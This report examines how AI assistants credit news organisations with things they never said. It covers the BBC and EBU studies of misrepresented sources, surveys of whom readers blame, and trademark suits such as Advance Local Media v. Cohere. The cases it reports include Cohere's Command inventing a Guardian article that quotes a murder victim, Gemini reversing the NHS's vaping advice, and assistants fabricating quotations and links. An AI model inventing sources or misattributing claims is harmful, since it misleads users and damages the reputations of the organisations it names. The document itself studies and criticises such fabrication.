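Futurism asked in 2023 whether OpenAI or its users were to blame for invented sources, and found no clear answer. Blame depends on whether anyone published the error. The people who wrote to The Guardian had not published anything, and were checking the reference by asking the archive. They could have saved staff time by mentioning that it came from ChatGPT, but only OpenAI could have prevented ChatGPT from inventing it. Changing a widely used model once also spares every archive from repeating the same search.

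Tay describes a design that would do this. The system gives each document it retrieves an identifier, and the model cites documents only by identifier. Ordinary software then confirms that the identifier belongs to a retrieved document and inserts the full reference. The model never writes a title or an author's name, so it cannot invent one. The method needs a defined collection to search, such as the ICRC's catalogue, and is less suited to the open web. A model can still misdescribe the document it cites.

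WinBuzzer could have prevented its false quotations with less effort than the AI provider could. The link given as the source of McSherry's words was fake, and Kasanmascheff could have discovered this by clicking on it. An Insider journalist made a similarly easy check in 2023, after ChatGPT named the AI researcher Kate Crawford as a leading critic of the podcaster Lex Fridman and supplied links as evidence. The journalist contacted Crawford, who said the links were fabricated. A site that ignores complaints and prints another invented name may not care about accuracy, however easy it is to check. In that case, the AI provider's safeguards may be EFF's only protection.

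Academic authors can verify their own references more easily than anyone else. An author who has read a source can produce a copy, whereas an outsider has to show that no copy exists anywhere. Journals could therefore ask authors for a link or a copy whenever a reference fails an automatic search. Many journals do not check references closely at present. In March 2026 Retraction Watch reported that a hospital librarian, not the journal, had spotted a "preposterous number" of invented references in a published Springer article.

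Google Scholar could limit the later spread by not creating entries for works it can't find. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two other large indexes, appear to do this already. The change would hurt people whose work is real but obscure, including Tay, whose blog posts appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them.

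## The BBC and EBU studies of misrepresented sources and reader blame

Individual complaints show that AI systems credit organizations with things they never said, but not how often this happens. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the EBU and BBC, is the largest attempt to measure it. Journalists judged 2,709 answers to common news questions and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and a significant problem with sources in 31%.

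These figures are now more than a year old. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) described plans to look for ways to continue the research "on a rolling basis", but the EBU does not appear to have released a new round. At a UN event in Geneva in July 2026, it called for enforceable rules on AI-generated news, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results in support. By then, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's annual news survey used chatbots for news, up from about 7% a year earlier.

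### How journalists tested the assistants

The BBC began with a smaller test in December 2024 and published the results the following February. Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, reports that the BBC put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and asked them to use BBC News as a source where possible. BBC journalists who knew the subjects rated the answers on criteria including accuracy, attribution, impartiality, context and treatment of BBC content. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers. The rate was highest for Gemini, at over 60%, and lowest for Perplexity, at just over 40%.

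Sixty-two answers quoted BBC articles, and the journalists found eight quotations, or 13%, that an assistant had altered or that did not appear on the cited page. Only ChatGPT made no such errors. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reports that almost a fifth of the answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors.

The assistants also misrepresented sources other than the BBC. Gemini claimed that the NHS, Britain's public health service, recommends that smokers who want to quit use methods other than vaping. The NHS does recommend vaping to those smokers, so Gemini attributed to it the opposite of its actual advice.

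For the second study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the same four assistants in 14 languages. They all asked 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", which the BBC and EBU had chosen from real searches. They used the free versions and collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Some broadcasters added questions about local news, but the main figures exclude these.

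In all, 271 journalists from the broadcasters rated the answers on five criteria:

- accuracy, with a separate question about direct quotations
- sourcing, or whether the cited sources supported the claims
- the separation of opinion from fact
- editorialization, meaning opinions that the assistant added and seemed to credit to the broadcaster
- context

An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer.

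### How often the answers misrepresented a broadcaster

| Significant problem | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 31% |
| Direct quotations (share of answers that contained any) | 4% | 11% | 11% | 20% | 12% |
| Editorialization (share of answers that drew on the broadcaster) | 3% | 4% | 7% | 11% | 6% |

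The 31% for sourcing is a share of answers, not claims, and the sourcing category includes answers with no link at all. It is therefore not a false-attribution rate, which would be the share of attributed claims that the named source did not make. A missing link prevents readers from checking an answer but does not attribute anything false to a publisher. This distinction matters most for Gemini, because 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page.

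Some of the study's other figures come closer to measuring harm to the named source. Of the answers that used the testing broadcaster as a source, 15% misrepresented its content with a significant inaccuracy or misquotation. For example, ChatGPT cited the Swiss broadcaster SRF for a statement that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but SRF's article said the EU was reluctant to criticize Hungary. The assistants also seriously misquoted someone in 128 answers, and 87 of these cited the testing broadcaster for at least one of the bad quotations.

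Gemini often used phrases like "according to RTVE", the Spanish broadcaster, but then linked to another organization's page or gave no link. The EBU and BBC found that such attributions were incorrect or unverifiable in 54% of Gemini's answers, but in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. One Gemini answer to NPR, the American public radio network, included the phrase "drawing from NPR sources" and listed 11 sources, none from NPR. The 54% figure probably overstates the harm, because a claim that nobody can trace to NPR may still match something NPR reported.

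Some answers misled readers about a broadcaster by misinterpreting its content or its lack of coverage. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini cited one of the broadcaster's comedy segments as if it were news. The Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity the same question. Perplexity found nothing about the salute on GPB's website, 1tv.ge, and treated this as a denial, stating that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". In another case, ChatGPT told the German broadcaster ZDF that ZDF had no information on the World Cup, which was false and, in ZDF's view, damaging to its reputation.

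Journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. Few users would spend that long, but an organization that wants to rebut a false answer may have to.

### Why the rates may not apply to ordinary use

Each broadcaster began its prompts with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". The researchers suspect that this explains much of Gemini's behaviour, because it named NPR as a source without finding any NPR pages. Someone who only asks how the Los Angeles fires started would probably see fewer claims attributed to any particular broadcaster, correctly or not. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens when a user requests a particular source than of how often assistants misuse a source's name unprompted.

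Many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test. With the blocks in place, the assistants would have had less genuine material to cite. The assistants might have invented more or mentioned the broadcasters less, and the study can't show which.

The judges also worked for the organizations whose reputations were at stake, so they could be strict with all the assistants, though they could not favour one over another. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected when ChatGPT described "positive steps" against climate change in an answer based mainly on NOS articles, because some people might think the measures inadequate or harmful. Many readers would not have noticed this problem. Staff at each broadcaster checked every problem that a colleague had rated as significant, and a central team checked the data again. These checks should have caught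 careless ratings, but not overly strict standards that all the broadcasters shared.

The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and DW recorded 53%. The researchers think that differences in how journalists applied the scale probably account for some of this variation. Identifying an invented quotation or a dead link requires less judgement than assessing tone or context, so the figures for quotations are probably more reliable than the overall 45%. The study had no human comparison, so it can't show whether ChatGPT misquotes the BBC more often than a newspaper does.

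The assistants have also changed since the test. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o then, but OpenAI had made a version of GPT-5 the default by the time the results came out. The BBC's figures suggest the assistants were improving. Between its two rounds of testing, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Serious sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10% of Copilot's answers, but Gemini's rate on BBC questions stayed at about 47%.

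Part of this improvement may come from easier questions. The broadcasters had to agree on the second set well in advance, so fewer questions concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. But the BBC used paid versions of three assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which could hide some progress. Newer models still have this problem when they work from memory, as Topaz and colleagues found with invented biomedical references in 2026, but the 2025 rates are a poor guide to how current assistants perform with web search.

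### Unsupported descriptions of sources

The study by Hagar and colleagues, of Northwestern University and the University of Minnesota, avoids two of these weaknesses. The person who judged the answers did not work for a publisher, and the prompts did not ask the tools to favour one outlet. The researchers also supplied the documents (150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States), so a failed web search can't explain the errors.

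Researchers put five questions, from very broad to very specific, to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads and cites them. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT could take at most 100. Of the 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM. Faulty answers often contained several errors, with an average of four in Gemini's.

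The tools made up several quotations but rarely invented people or numbers. More often, they described sources in ways that the documents did not support, such as calling an article "written for a general audience" or a court filing "intended for legal practitioners". Mistakes like these would hardly damage a newspaper or a court, but Gemini's similar mistake of calling SVT a critic of Viktor Orbán could do far more harm. In another answer, ChatGPT presented the possible TikTok ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, which attributed to the cited document's publisher a political claim that the document did not contain.

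NotebookLM may have done better because it ties its answers to cited passages, as the researchers suggest. But the tools also differed in their models and in how they handled documents. The comparison also rests on only 40 answers. Two of NotebookLM's 15 answers were faulty, compared with 10 of the 25 from the other two tools combined.

### Whom readers blame

The BBC and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,000 people in the UK about errors in AI summaries of news. Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, reports that 36% said AI providers should ensure responses are accurate, and 31% said the government or regulators should set and enforce the rules. Another 23% said news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name, even when the AI made the mistake. The figures total 90%, which suggests that respondents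 had to choose one answer.

The survey also found that 35% "instinctively agree" that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. This figure probably comes from a separate question that asked people whether they agreed with a statement. People often agree with a statement they would not have picked from a list, so the gap between 23% and 35% is not surprising. On either figure, a large minority hold a news source such as the BBC responsible for errors made by AI.

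The BBC's researchers say this is because people expect a trusted source to "protect how your work is represented". But a source often has no way to do that. The BBC could not correct Apple's false alerts itself and waited about a month for a public reply.

In the same survey, 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. These are people's predictions about themselves, and their actual behaviour could differ in either direction. Someone who has relied on the BBC for decades, for example, may forget one bad summary within a week. The question also assumes that the reader knows about the error, but most readers of a false answer may never discover it. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Some respondents may also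 have imagined that the original article was wrong, which would be a reasonable basis for trusting the source less.

The survey could also understate the loss, because it asked about summaries that people knew an AI had written, whereas the iPhone alerts gave readers little sign that an AI had written them. A reader who thinks the BBC wrote a false headline has no reason to blame anyone else. Just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, also told the BBC that they completely trust AI to summarize information accurately. These people may be slower to suspect the assistant when a summary turns out to be false.

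A second Ipsos survey, of 1,000 people in the UK, looked at how trust in a source affects trust in an AI answer. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes the results for the Association of Online Publishers, a trade body that commissioned the survey and has an interest in showing that its members' names are valuable. When people completely trusted the cited source, more than 90% trusted the answer. That share fell to about 25% for a source they neither trusted nor distrusted, and to about 10% for one they completely distrusted.

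These are correlations, and trusting people may trust both the newspaper and the assistant. If the source's name does make people trust the answer, a false answer gains the most credibility when it names a highly trusted organization, which also has the most trust to lose. The survey does not show that the organization loses trust as a result.

Researchers could measure that loss directly with an experiment. They could give two randomly chosen groups the same false answer, name the BBC as its source for only one group, tell both groups that the answer was false, and then compare how much each trusts the BBC. Measuring trust again a month later would show whether the effect lasts. The 42% figure is not a substitute for this experiment because it does not record a change in anyone's trust.

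### Replies from the AI companies

According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI was the only company to respond immediately to the BBC's February results. It repeated its statement to the Tow Center about working with partners on citation accuracy, and said it respected publishers' preferences, which they can set in robots.txt, a file specifying which pages web crawlers may visit. It also told the BBC that ChatGPT helped 300 million weekly users find good content through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution".

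This reply deals mainly with access to publishers' work and the traffic that links can bring. Blocking OpenAI's crawler does not stop ChatGPT from inventing an article under a publisher's name. Attribution is a benefit only when it is correct. If ChatGPT misquotes a broadcaster, a clear link and a prominent name make the error more convincing.

Reuters asked all four companies to comment on the October study. *Top Chatbots Found to Misrepresent News* reports that Google had earlier said it welcomed feedback on Gemini, and that OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were trying to resolve hallucinations. Perplexity's website claimed 93.9% factual accuracy for one of its "Deep Research" modes. That figure is hard to compare with the study's results because the study tested Perplexity's free default version. Also, a factually accurate statement can still be credited to an organization that never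 made it.

The BBC and EBU want AI developers to publish their own error rates regularly, by language and by market. The EBU has also joined other media groups in asking the companies, through a campaign called "Facts In: Facts Out", to take more responsibility for how their products handle news. None of the companies has said in its statements how often its assistant names the wrong source.

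## Advance Local Media v. Cohere and trademark law on invented articles

On 13 February 2025, fourteen news and magazine publishers sued the AI company Cohere in New York, partly over articles that its model allegedly invented and credited to them. The plaintiffs include The Guardian, The Atlantic, Forbes, Politico and the Toronto Star. The case is named after another plaintiff, Advance Local Media, which publishes regional newspapers in the United States.

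Cohere is a Canadian company that sells the Command family of language models, mainly to businesses. Most of the suit concerns copyright, and the publishers list more than 4,000 articles they accuse Cohere of copying. Axios' *News publishers sue Cohere for copyright and trademark infringement* (2025) compares the case to the suit *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. The publishers also made two claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, over articles they never wrote.

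### An invented Guardian article

Users of Cohere's Command could turn retrieval-augmented generation on or off. According to Advance Local Media's *Complaint* (2025), Command often reproduced real articles almost word for word when retrieval was on. When retrieval was off, it had no article to draw on, so it often made up the text of a requested article and presented it under the publisher's name without warning the user.

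The complaint's main example involves a real Guardian article, published on 7 October 2024, about survivors of the Nova music festival massacre in Israel who had returned to the site a year later. With retrieval off, the publishers' investigators prompted Command with the newspaper's name and the headline. Command returned what it labelled an excerpt from the requested article, dated 29 June 2022 and attributed to Luke Harding. The headline was almost right, but "Nova" had become "Nova Scotia", and the text described a 2020 mass shooting in that Canadian province.

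In the invented article, the main character, Tom Bagley, found a burning police car in his driveway and later returned with other survivors to remember the dead. Command quoted him as saying "The pain will never leave", a quotation taken from The Guardian's report on the festival. The real Bagley could not have said this, because the gunman had killed him.

This is entity conflation combined with a lot of invention. A careful reader might notice that the date was more than a year before the festival massacre, but few readers outside Nova Scotia would know that the man quoted was dead. A newspaper that really had printed an interview with a murder victim after his death would face a scandal. The publishers argue that such articles damage their product, accurate and well-written journalism.

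Copyright law is little help against invented text, as EFF also found. The publishers therefore claimed infringement of their registered trademarks and false designation of origin, a claim that can also protect unregistered names. Both claims use the same legal test. Unlike some publishers in other AI cases, they did not claim dilution. They want damages, Cohere's profits and a court order to stop the conduct, and they allege that Cohere acted knowingly because it was aware that its models hallucinate.

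Cohere asked Judge Colleen McMahon to dismiss the trademark claims and parts of the copyright claims. She refused on 13 November in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* (McMahon, 2025). At this stage a judge assumes that the facts the plaintiffs allege are true and asks only whether they would support a plausible legal claim, so McMahon did not decide whether Cohere had infringed anyone's trademark or whether any reader had been confused.

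### Whether Cohere used the names in commerce

A trademark claim of this kind requires that the publishers own valid marks, that Cohere used them in commerce without consent, and that the use is likely to confuse consumers about who made or sponsored a product. Cohere did not dispute in its motion that the marks were valid.

Cohere disputed that it had used the newspapers' names in commerce. Its customers pay for access to a model, regardless of what the model writes, and each answer appears once to one user. Cohere argued that a newspaper's name in such an answer neither appears on anything Cohere sells nor advertises anything.

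McMahon found that consumers plausibly saw the marks in connection with a commercial transaction, because Cohere offered a free online trial to win paying customers, and people using the trial could be shown the publishers' names on invented articles. Cohere cited a 2005 appeal ruling, *1-800 Contacts v. WhenU.com*, about software that showed pop-up advertisements to visitors to a contact lens seller's website. The seller lost, but the pop-ups had never displayed its trademark, whereas Command allegedly displayed The Guardian's.

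McMahon also accepted that false attribution could divert readers. Someone who believes that Command has supplied The Guardian's article has less reason to visit The Guardian, which then loses advertising or subscription income. This reasoning is weaker than the point about the free trial, because the passages on lost income that McMahon quotes from the complaint describe copies of genuine articles, which are much better substitutes for the originals than fake ones are. Still, a reader who does not know that an article is fake may well stop looking for the real one.

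### Why identical names made confusion easier to allege

Federal courts in New York usually assess confusion with eight factors from *Polaroid v. Polarad* (1961). These are the strength of the plaintiff's mark, its similarity to the defendant's, how closely the products compete, whether the plaintiff is likely to enter the defendant's market, any actual confusion, the defendant's good faith, the quality of the defendant's product and the sophistication of the buyers.

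The test is designed for similar names, such as "Polarad" and "Polaroid". Command allegedly used the publishers' exact names, and Cohere did not deny it. McMahon therefore held that the publishers' complaint did not have to address the test's eight factors.

This shortcut makes sense when a name works as a label, but any mention of The Guardian, even a true one, uses an identical name. The name is likely to confuse readers about the source only if they take it as a label on the text they are reading, as they probably would with a complete article under a headline and byline.

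McMahon also found confusion plausible on the facts alleged, because users could not easily tell that an article was invented and several of the publishers had publicly licensed their work to other AI companies. OpenAI, for example, has permission to use articles from Politico and Business Insider in ChatGPT's answers, so a Command user could reasonably assume that Cohere had a similar deal. A charity or regulator that has never licensed anything to an AI company could not make this licensing argument.

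### Attribution as a defence

Nominative fair use lets people use a trademark to refer to the owner's product, as a garage does when it advertises that it repairs Volkswagens. Cohere argued that Command used the publishers' names this way, to identify the article the user had requested. In its view, the fact that the article was wrong had "no bearing on the nature of the use".

In Advance Local Media's *Publishers' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the publishers replied that on this logic any company could put Chanel's name on its own handbags, so long as it only meant to "identify" them. They cited a 2020 decision about The RealReal, a luxury reseller, in which the court distinguished between using Chanel's name to sell genuine Chanel products and using it on alleged counterfeits. McMahon agreed with the comparison and wrote that the doctrine does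 not let a defendant use a trademark "to falsely attribute its own goods to the plaintiff".

In one of the complaint's exhibits, an investigator asked Command for an article from the *Fort Worth Star-Telegram*. Command answered "Here is the article from the Fort Worth Star-Telegram" and then made up the details. The publishers concede that Command could lawfully have used the newspaper's name to say that it did not have access to the article. On this issue, they are asking Cohere to have Command refuse when it lacks the article. That is easier to build than a model that never makes mistakes, and the user would lose only a fake article.

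Mondaq's *Cited and Indicted*, a reprint of a law firm's note, overstates this part of the ruling by reporting that the court found nominative fair use inapplicable. That matches a heading in the decision, but in the text McMahon wrote only that she was "doubtful" about the defence and would not decide it yet. The note also suggests, with better support, that this may be the first decision to hold that misattributed hallucinations can create liability under the Lanham Act.

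### The Dastar problem

Cohere also relied on *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox*, a 2003 Supreme Court decision. Dastar had edited a television series about the Second World War, whose copyright had expired, and sold it on videotape as its own work. Fox and others sued for false designation of origin because Dastar had not credited the series. The Supreme Court ruled that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the physical product, which was Dastar, not the author of the material recorded on it. Otherwise, creators could use trademark law to control a work after their copyright had run out.

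Some trademark scholars thought that this reading would also defeat claims over invented articles. If "origin" excludes authorship, this part of the statute does not cover a false statement that The Guardian wrote an article. The difficulty is greater for a chatbot's answer because it has no physical product separate from its words. Cohere made the related argument that trademark law should not apply to "communicative products" such as Command's answers.

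McMahon distinguished the case from *Dastar*, in which Dastar had sold someone else's work as its own, which lawyers call reverse passing off. The publishers accuse Cohere of ordinary passing off, or presenting its own text as theirs, and McMahon found nothing in *Dastar* that rules out such a claim. The publishers had also quoted an earlier appeal ruling that a book buyer, like a buyer of canned peas, has a right not to be misled about the product's source.

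The Supreme Court's concern about stretching copyright has little force in this case, because The Guardian has no copyright in an article it did not write. But McMahon dealt with *Dastar* in a single paragraph, partly because Cohere had cited nothing to extend it to passing off. An appeal court could look more closely at whether "origin" can include authorship in one kind of claim but exclude it in the other. If the publishers lost on that point, they could still argue that readers thought The Guardian had approved the article, whoever wrote it, because the statute also covers confusion about sponsorship or approval.

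### Cohere's objections to the evidence

Cohere's remaining arguments concern whether such outputs occur, or confuse anyone, in ordinary use. The publishers' investigators produced the examples, and Cohere contends that they had to break its terms of service to obtain outputs for the copyright claims. It says that no genuine customer would use Command to fetch newspaper articles, and that its customers are businesses, which use the models privately for their own work and are harder to mislead than the general public. Cohere described the invented articles as "nothing more than an error". It also argued that the law requires an "appreciable number" of people to be confused, and the publishers had not identified any.

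These objections have some merit. The Guardian example required a user to turn retrieval off, or leave it off, and then ask for a particular article by its headline. People who want the news have good reason to keep retrieval on. The publishers allege that Command "often" invents articles under these conditions, but they give no rate and do not estimate how many users make such requests.

On the other hand, Cohere had advertised Command as a way to "access the latest news", and its free demonstration opened with a ready-made request to summarize technology news. The publishers point out that people in businesses also read newspapers, and that many companies pay for licences to do so. They also allege that some users do not understand what turning off retrieval does. They can't easily get evidence of real use because, as with other AI assistants, outsiders can't see the answers customers receive.

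McMahon rejected Cohere's objections for the time being. She noted that courts often accept evidence from a plaintiff's investigators and that the publishers did not need to show actual confusion in a complaint. But she set aside several precedents Cohere cited because courts had decided them after discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. In one of them, a 1998 copyright case, West Publishing could point to no infringement except by its own lawyers. Cohere can cite these precedents again after discovery, when they may carry more weight.

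### The case since November 2025

Cohere had filed its answer to the complaint by early December 2025. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which tracks AI copyright suits, lists 17 defences in *Cohere files answer to Advance Local Media's Complaint* (2025). They include trademark fair use, "No Trademark Use" and lack of injury. Cohere also now questions whether the publishers' marks are distinctive enough to be protected, which it did not raise in its motion.

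In discovery, a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to give Cohere their policies on using AI in their newsrooms, according to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*. Cohere may hope to use these policies to weaken the publishers' contrast between their journalism and machine-written text. A newspaper that publishes AI-assisted articles would find it harder to argue that AI writing under its name is harmful in itself, though that would not excuse an invented interview with a dead man.

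The next important date is 18 December 2026, when motions for summary judgment are due, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere* (2026). In such a motion, one side asks the judge to decide a claim without a trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) listed the case as still before McMahon at the end of August, and she does not seem to have ruled on the trademark claims again since.

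By then, the publishers may need more than their investigators' examples. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) asks whether the publishers must show, for their copyright claims, that infringing outputs reached real users, and notes that the same issue came up in the English case *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. For the trademark claims, the obvious place to look would be Cohere's own records, but they may be incomplete because some customers run Command on their own computers.

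### Which false attributions the theory reaches

The publishers' theory best fits a complete invented document, with a headline and a date, under a name the publisher has registered. It may also fit Apple's false news alerts and Google's AI-written headlines in Discover, which appeared to be the publisher's own text.

Trademark law is much harder to apply to a single false sentence. A user who reads "According to the BBC, a court fined clinic X for fraud" knows that the assistant wrote the answer and is misled only about what the BBC reported. This is closer to a false rumour that Chanel has recalled a bag than to a counterfeit bag. The BBC would have to persuade a court that the sentence made readers think the BBC had supplied or approved the answer. Cohere's attribution defence would also be stronger, because nobody can refer to the BBC's reporting, rightly or wrongly, without naming the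 BBC.

Answers that display a publisher's logo beside text the publisher did not write fall between these two cases. The law firm Reed Smith, in *Citation Frustration Part II*, warns AI developers that source panels, citation badges and branded summaries could lead to trademark claims. It advises them to show a publisher's name only after confirming that the answer matches the cited source. This is cautious advice to clients and goes further than McMahon's ruling, which concerned whole articles. But if developers followed it, it would protect named sources from many errors that trademark law may not cover.

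The theory also requires the source to have a trademark, a name that identifies someone's goods or services. Nonprofits can qualify, and the publishers' brief relies on cases brought by Planned Parenthood and by a political group, United We Stand America. EFF or the Red Cross might therefore be able to sue over an invented report. Without lost subscriptions to cite, they would need to rely more on how the AI company used their names to promote its product. A scholar such as Ben Williamson, whose name appeared on an article he never wrote, would usually have no trademark.

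One remedy the publishers want could make false attribution more common. Besides an order against trademark infringement, they have asked the court to stop Command from retrieving their copyrighted articles. Command would then handle every request for a Guardian article without retrieval, as it did when the investigators turned retrieval off. It might invent more articles as a result, unless Cohere also trained it to refuse such requests.

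## Dilution and false attribution claims by The New York Times, Dow Jones, Britannica and ANI

The New York Times, Dow Jones and Britannica have all claimed trademark dilution, which does not require proof of confusion, against AI companies other than Cohere. The publishers suing Cohere did not claim it. Outside the United States, the Indian news agency ANI and two Japanese newspapers have complained of false attribution under other laws. In Britain, Getty Images won part of a trademark case over AI-generated pictures that carried its watermarks.

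### How a false attribution could tarnish a trademark

US federal law recognizes two kinds of dilution. Blurring makes a famous mark less distinctive, as would probably happen if another company sold Kodak pianos. Tarnishment harms the mark's reputation. In 2010, for example, a federal appeals court ruled that the name of a sex shop, Victor's Little Secret, was likely to tarnish Victoria's Secret, even though shoppers were unlikely to confuse the two businesses.

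The owner must show that its mark is famous, that the defendant began using it in commerce after it became famous, and that this use is likely to blur or tarnish the mark.

The Times made this claim when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. In one example, someone asked an OpenAI model for an essay on major newspapers' reports linking orange juice to non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. The model cited a Times article of 10 January 2020 that did not exist. The prompt implied that newspapers had reported such a link, which probably made the model more likely to invent an article. In another example, Microsoft's Bing Chat listed the 15 most heart-healthy foods and attributed the list to a real Times article that did not mention 12 of them.

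Eight regional newspapers sued the same companies in April 2024, in a case named after the New York *Daily News*. They alleged that a chatbot credited the *Chicago Tribune* with recommending an infant lounger that its maker had recalled after babies died, and *The Denver Post* with research showing that smoking could cure asthma. Four of the newspapers (the *Tribune*, the *Post*, the *Daily News* and *The Mercury News*) claimed dilution, arguing that OpenAI and Microsoft had put the papers' names on "lower-quality and inaccurate writing".

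Not having to prove confusion helps these newspapers less than it might seem, because the lounger recommendation damages the *Tribune* mostly by confusing readers into thinking the *Tribune* made it. Readers who know that the chatbot invented the recommendation have less reason to think badly of the paper, though the BBC's survey with Ipsos suggested that some may still do so. A dilution claim might cover that loss of trust.

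### The fame requirement

OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein to dismiss the four newspapers' federal dilution claim, arguing that they had not shown their names were famous. Stein refused on 4 April 2025, in the Southern District of New York's *Opinion* (2025). The newspapers had cited more than a century of publication each, circulation in all 50 states and 30 Pulitzer Prizes between them. As in the Cohere case, the judge assumed at this stage that the allegations were true.

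Stein did not decide whether a false attribution tarnishes a newspaper's mark, because OpenAI had disputed only whether the newspapers' marks were famous. OpenAI had not asked him to dismiss the Times's dilution claim, so *Journalistic Implications of AI* wrongly includes the Times among the newspapers whose claim he upheld.

The publisher Ziff Davis had less success with the same argument. It sued OpenAI in April 2025, alleging among other things that ChatGPT inaccurately attributed content to it. Ziff Davis claimed that seven of its marks were famous, but Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, accepted this only for Mashable and dismissed the dilution claim for the other six, including CNET, IGN and *PCMag*.

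Ziff Davis had tied Mashable's awards and readership to its registered mark, but for the other six sites it had shown at most that the publications were well known. It also gave no revenue figures for individual marks. Audience size did not explain the difference, since Mashable had 12.9 million visitors a month and the others had between 3.2 million and 23.9 million. Better drafting might have saved some of the claims for the other sites, but an organization that can't afford such evidence, or isn't known across the country, is unlikely to pass the test.

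In *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, Sookman reads the decision as confirming that a trademark owner can claim dilution over AI output that contains none of the owner's content. Such a claim would cover a wholly invented article, which copyright does not.

The four newspapers also sued under a New York dilution statute, which protects distinctive marks that are not nationally famous. It could therefore help some regional newspapers and charities that federal dilution law excludes. Microsoft argued that the claim would let New York regulate trade in other states, which the US Constitution restricts. Stein rejected the argument because the statute does not discriminate against out-of-state businesses.

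### Why dilution faded from the OpenAI litigation

On 26 June 2026 the *Daily News* group asked Stein for permission to drop its dilution claims, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Daily News plaintiffs follow New York Times' strategy* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* reports that Stein dismissed further claims in the Times and Ziff Davis cases on 6 August, but does not specify which. Trademarks do not appear in the headings of OpenAI's September motion for summary judgment, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The *Daily News* case therefore probably no longer includes dilution claims, but the status of the Times's own dilution claim is less clear.

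The newspapers may have concentrated on their most valuable claims. A federal dilution claim usually leads only to an order to stop, and the trademark owner can get money only if the defendant acted wilfully. The news publishers assert copyright in 10.8 million works and want statutory damages for each article, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The "market dilution" discussed in their briefs is a separate copyright theory that cheap AI-generated text reduces demand for human work. Stein had not ruled on summary judgment by 2 November, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

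In OpenAI's copyright defence, its economist, Avi Goldfarb, compared people's browsing before and after they took up ChatGPT and found no effect on their visits to the publishers' websites. The Times also passed 12 million subscribers in 2025. These findings count against a large overall loss of readers, but they don't measure whether people who saw a false attribution trusted the Times less. The Times could have lost trust among that smaller group while gaining subscribers overall.

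The case has also produced records that could be used to measure false attribution directly. OpenAI had to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and its expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in them. Searching the same conversations for claims credited to the Times, and checking a sample against its archive, would give a false-attribution rate in ordinary use, because no user would have written those prompts for a lawsuit.

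### Invented passages credited to the *New York Post*

Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, and the *New York Post* sued Perplexity on 21 October 2024. Both belong to News Corp. In one example from their complaint, Perplexity reproduced two paragraphs of a *Post* article about a dispute between the US congressman Jim Jordan and the European commissioner Thierry Breton. It then added five paragraphs on free speech and online regulation that were not in the article, and the genuine opening made the invented part harder to detect.

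Perplexity's website listed "Skip the Links" as the first reason to use the service, according to Dow Jones' *News Corp vs Perplexity* (2024). A reader who skipped the links would not see where the *Post*'s text ended. Morris, Manning & Martin's *News Corp. Sues Perplexity AI for Trademark Violations* (2024) summarizes the alleged harm as damage to the publishers' reputations, revenue and licensing opportunities.

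The publishers claim both dilution and false designation of origin. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, told WIRED in 2024 that he doubted the dilution claim. He said dilution happens when a company uses a famous mark on its own goods or services in a way that makes the mark less distinctive, and he did not see that here. He also thought *Dastar* might defeat the false designation claim.

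The statute gives his doubts some support. It defines tarnishment as harm from an association that arises because the defendant's mark resembles the famous one. Victor's Little Secret fits this definition, but Perplexity used the *Post*'s own name to identify a supposed source, rather than adopting a similar name. The statute also exempts nominative fair use and "all forms of news reporting and news commentary", and an AI company could argue that its answers to news questions qualify.

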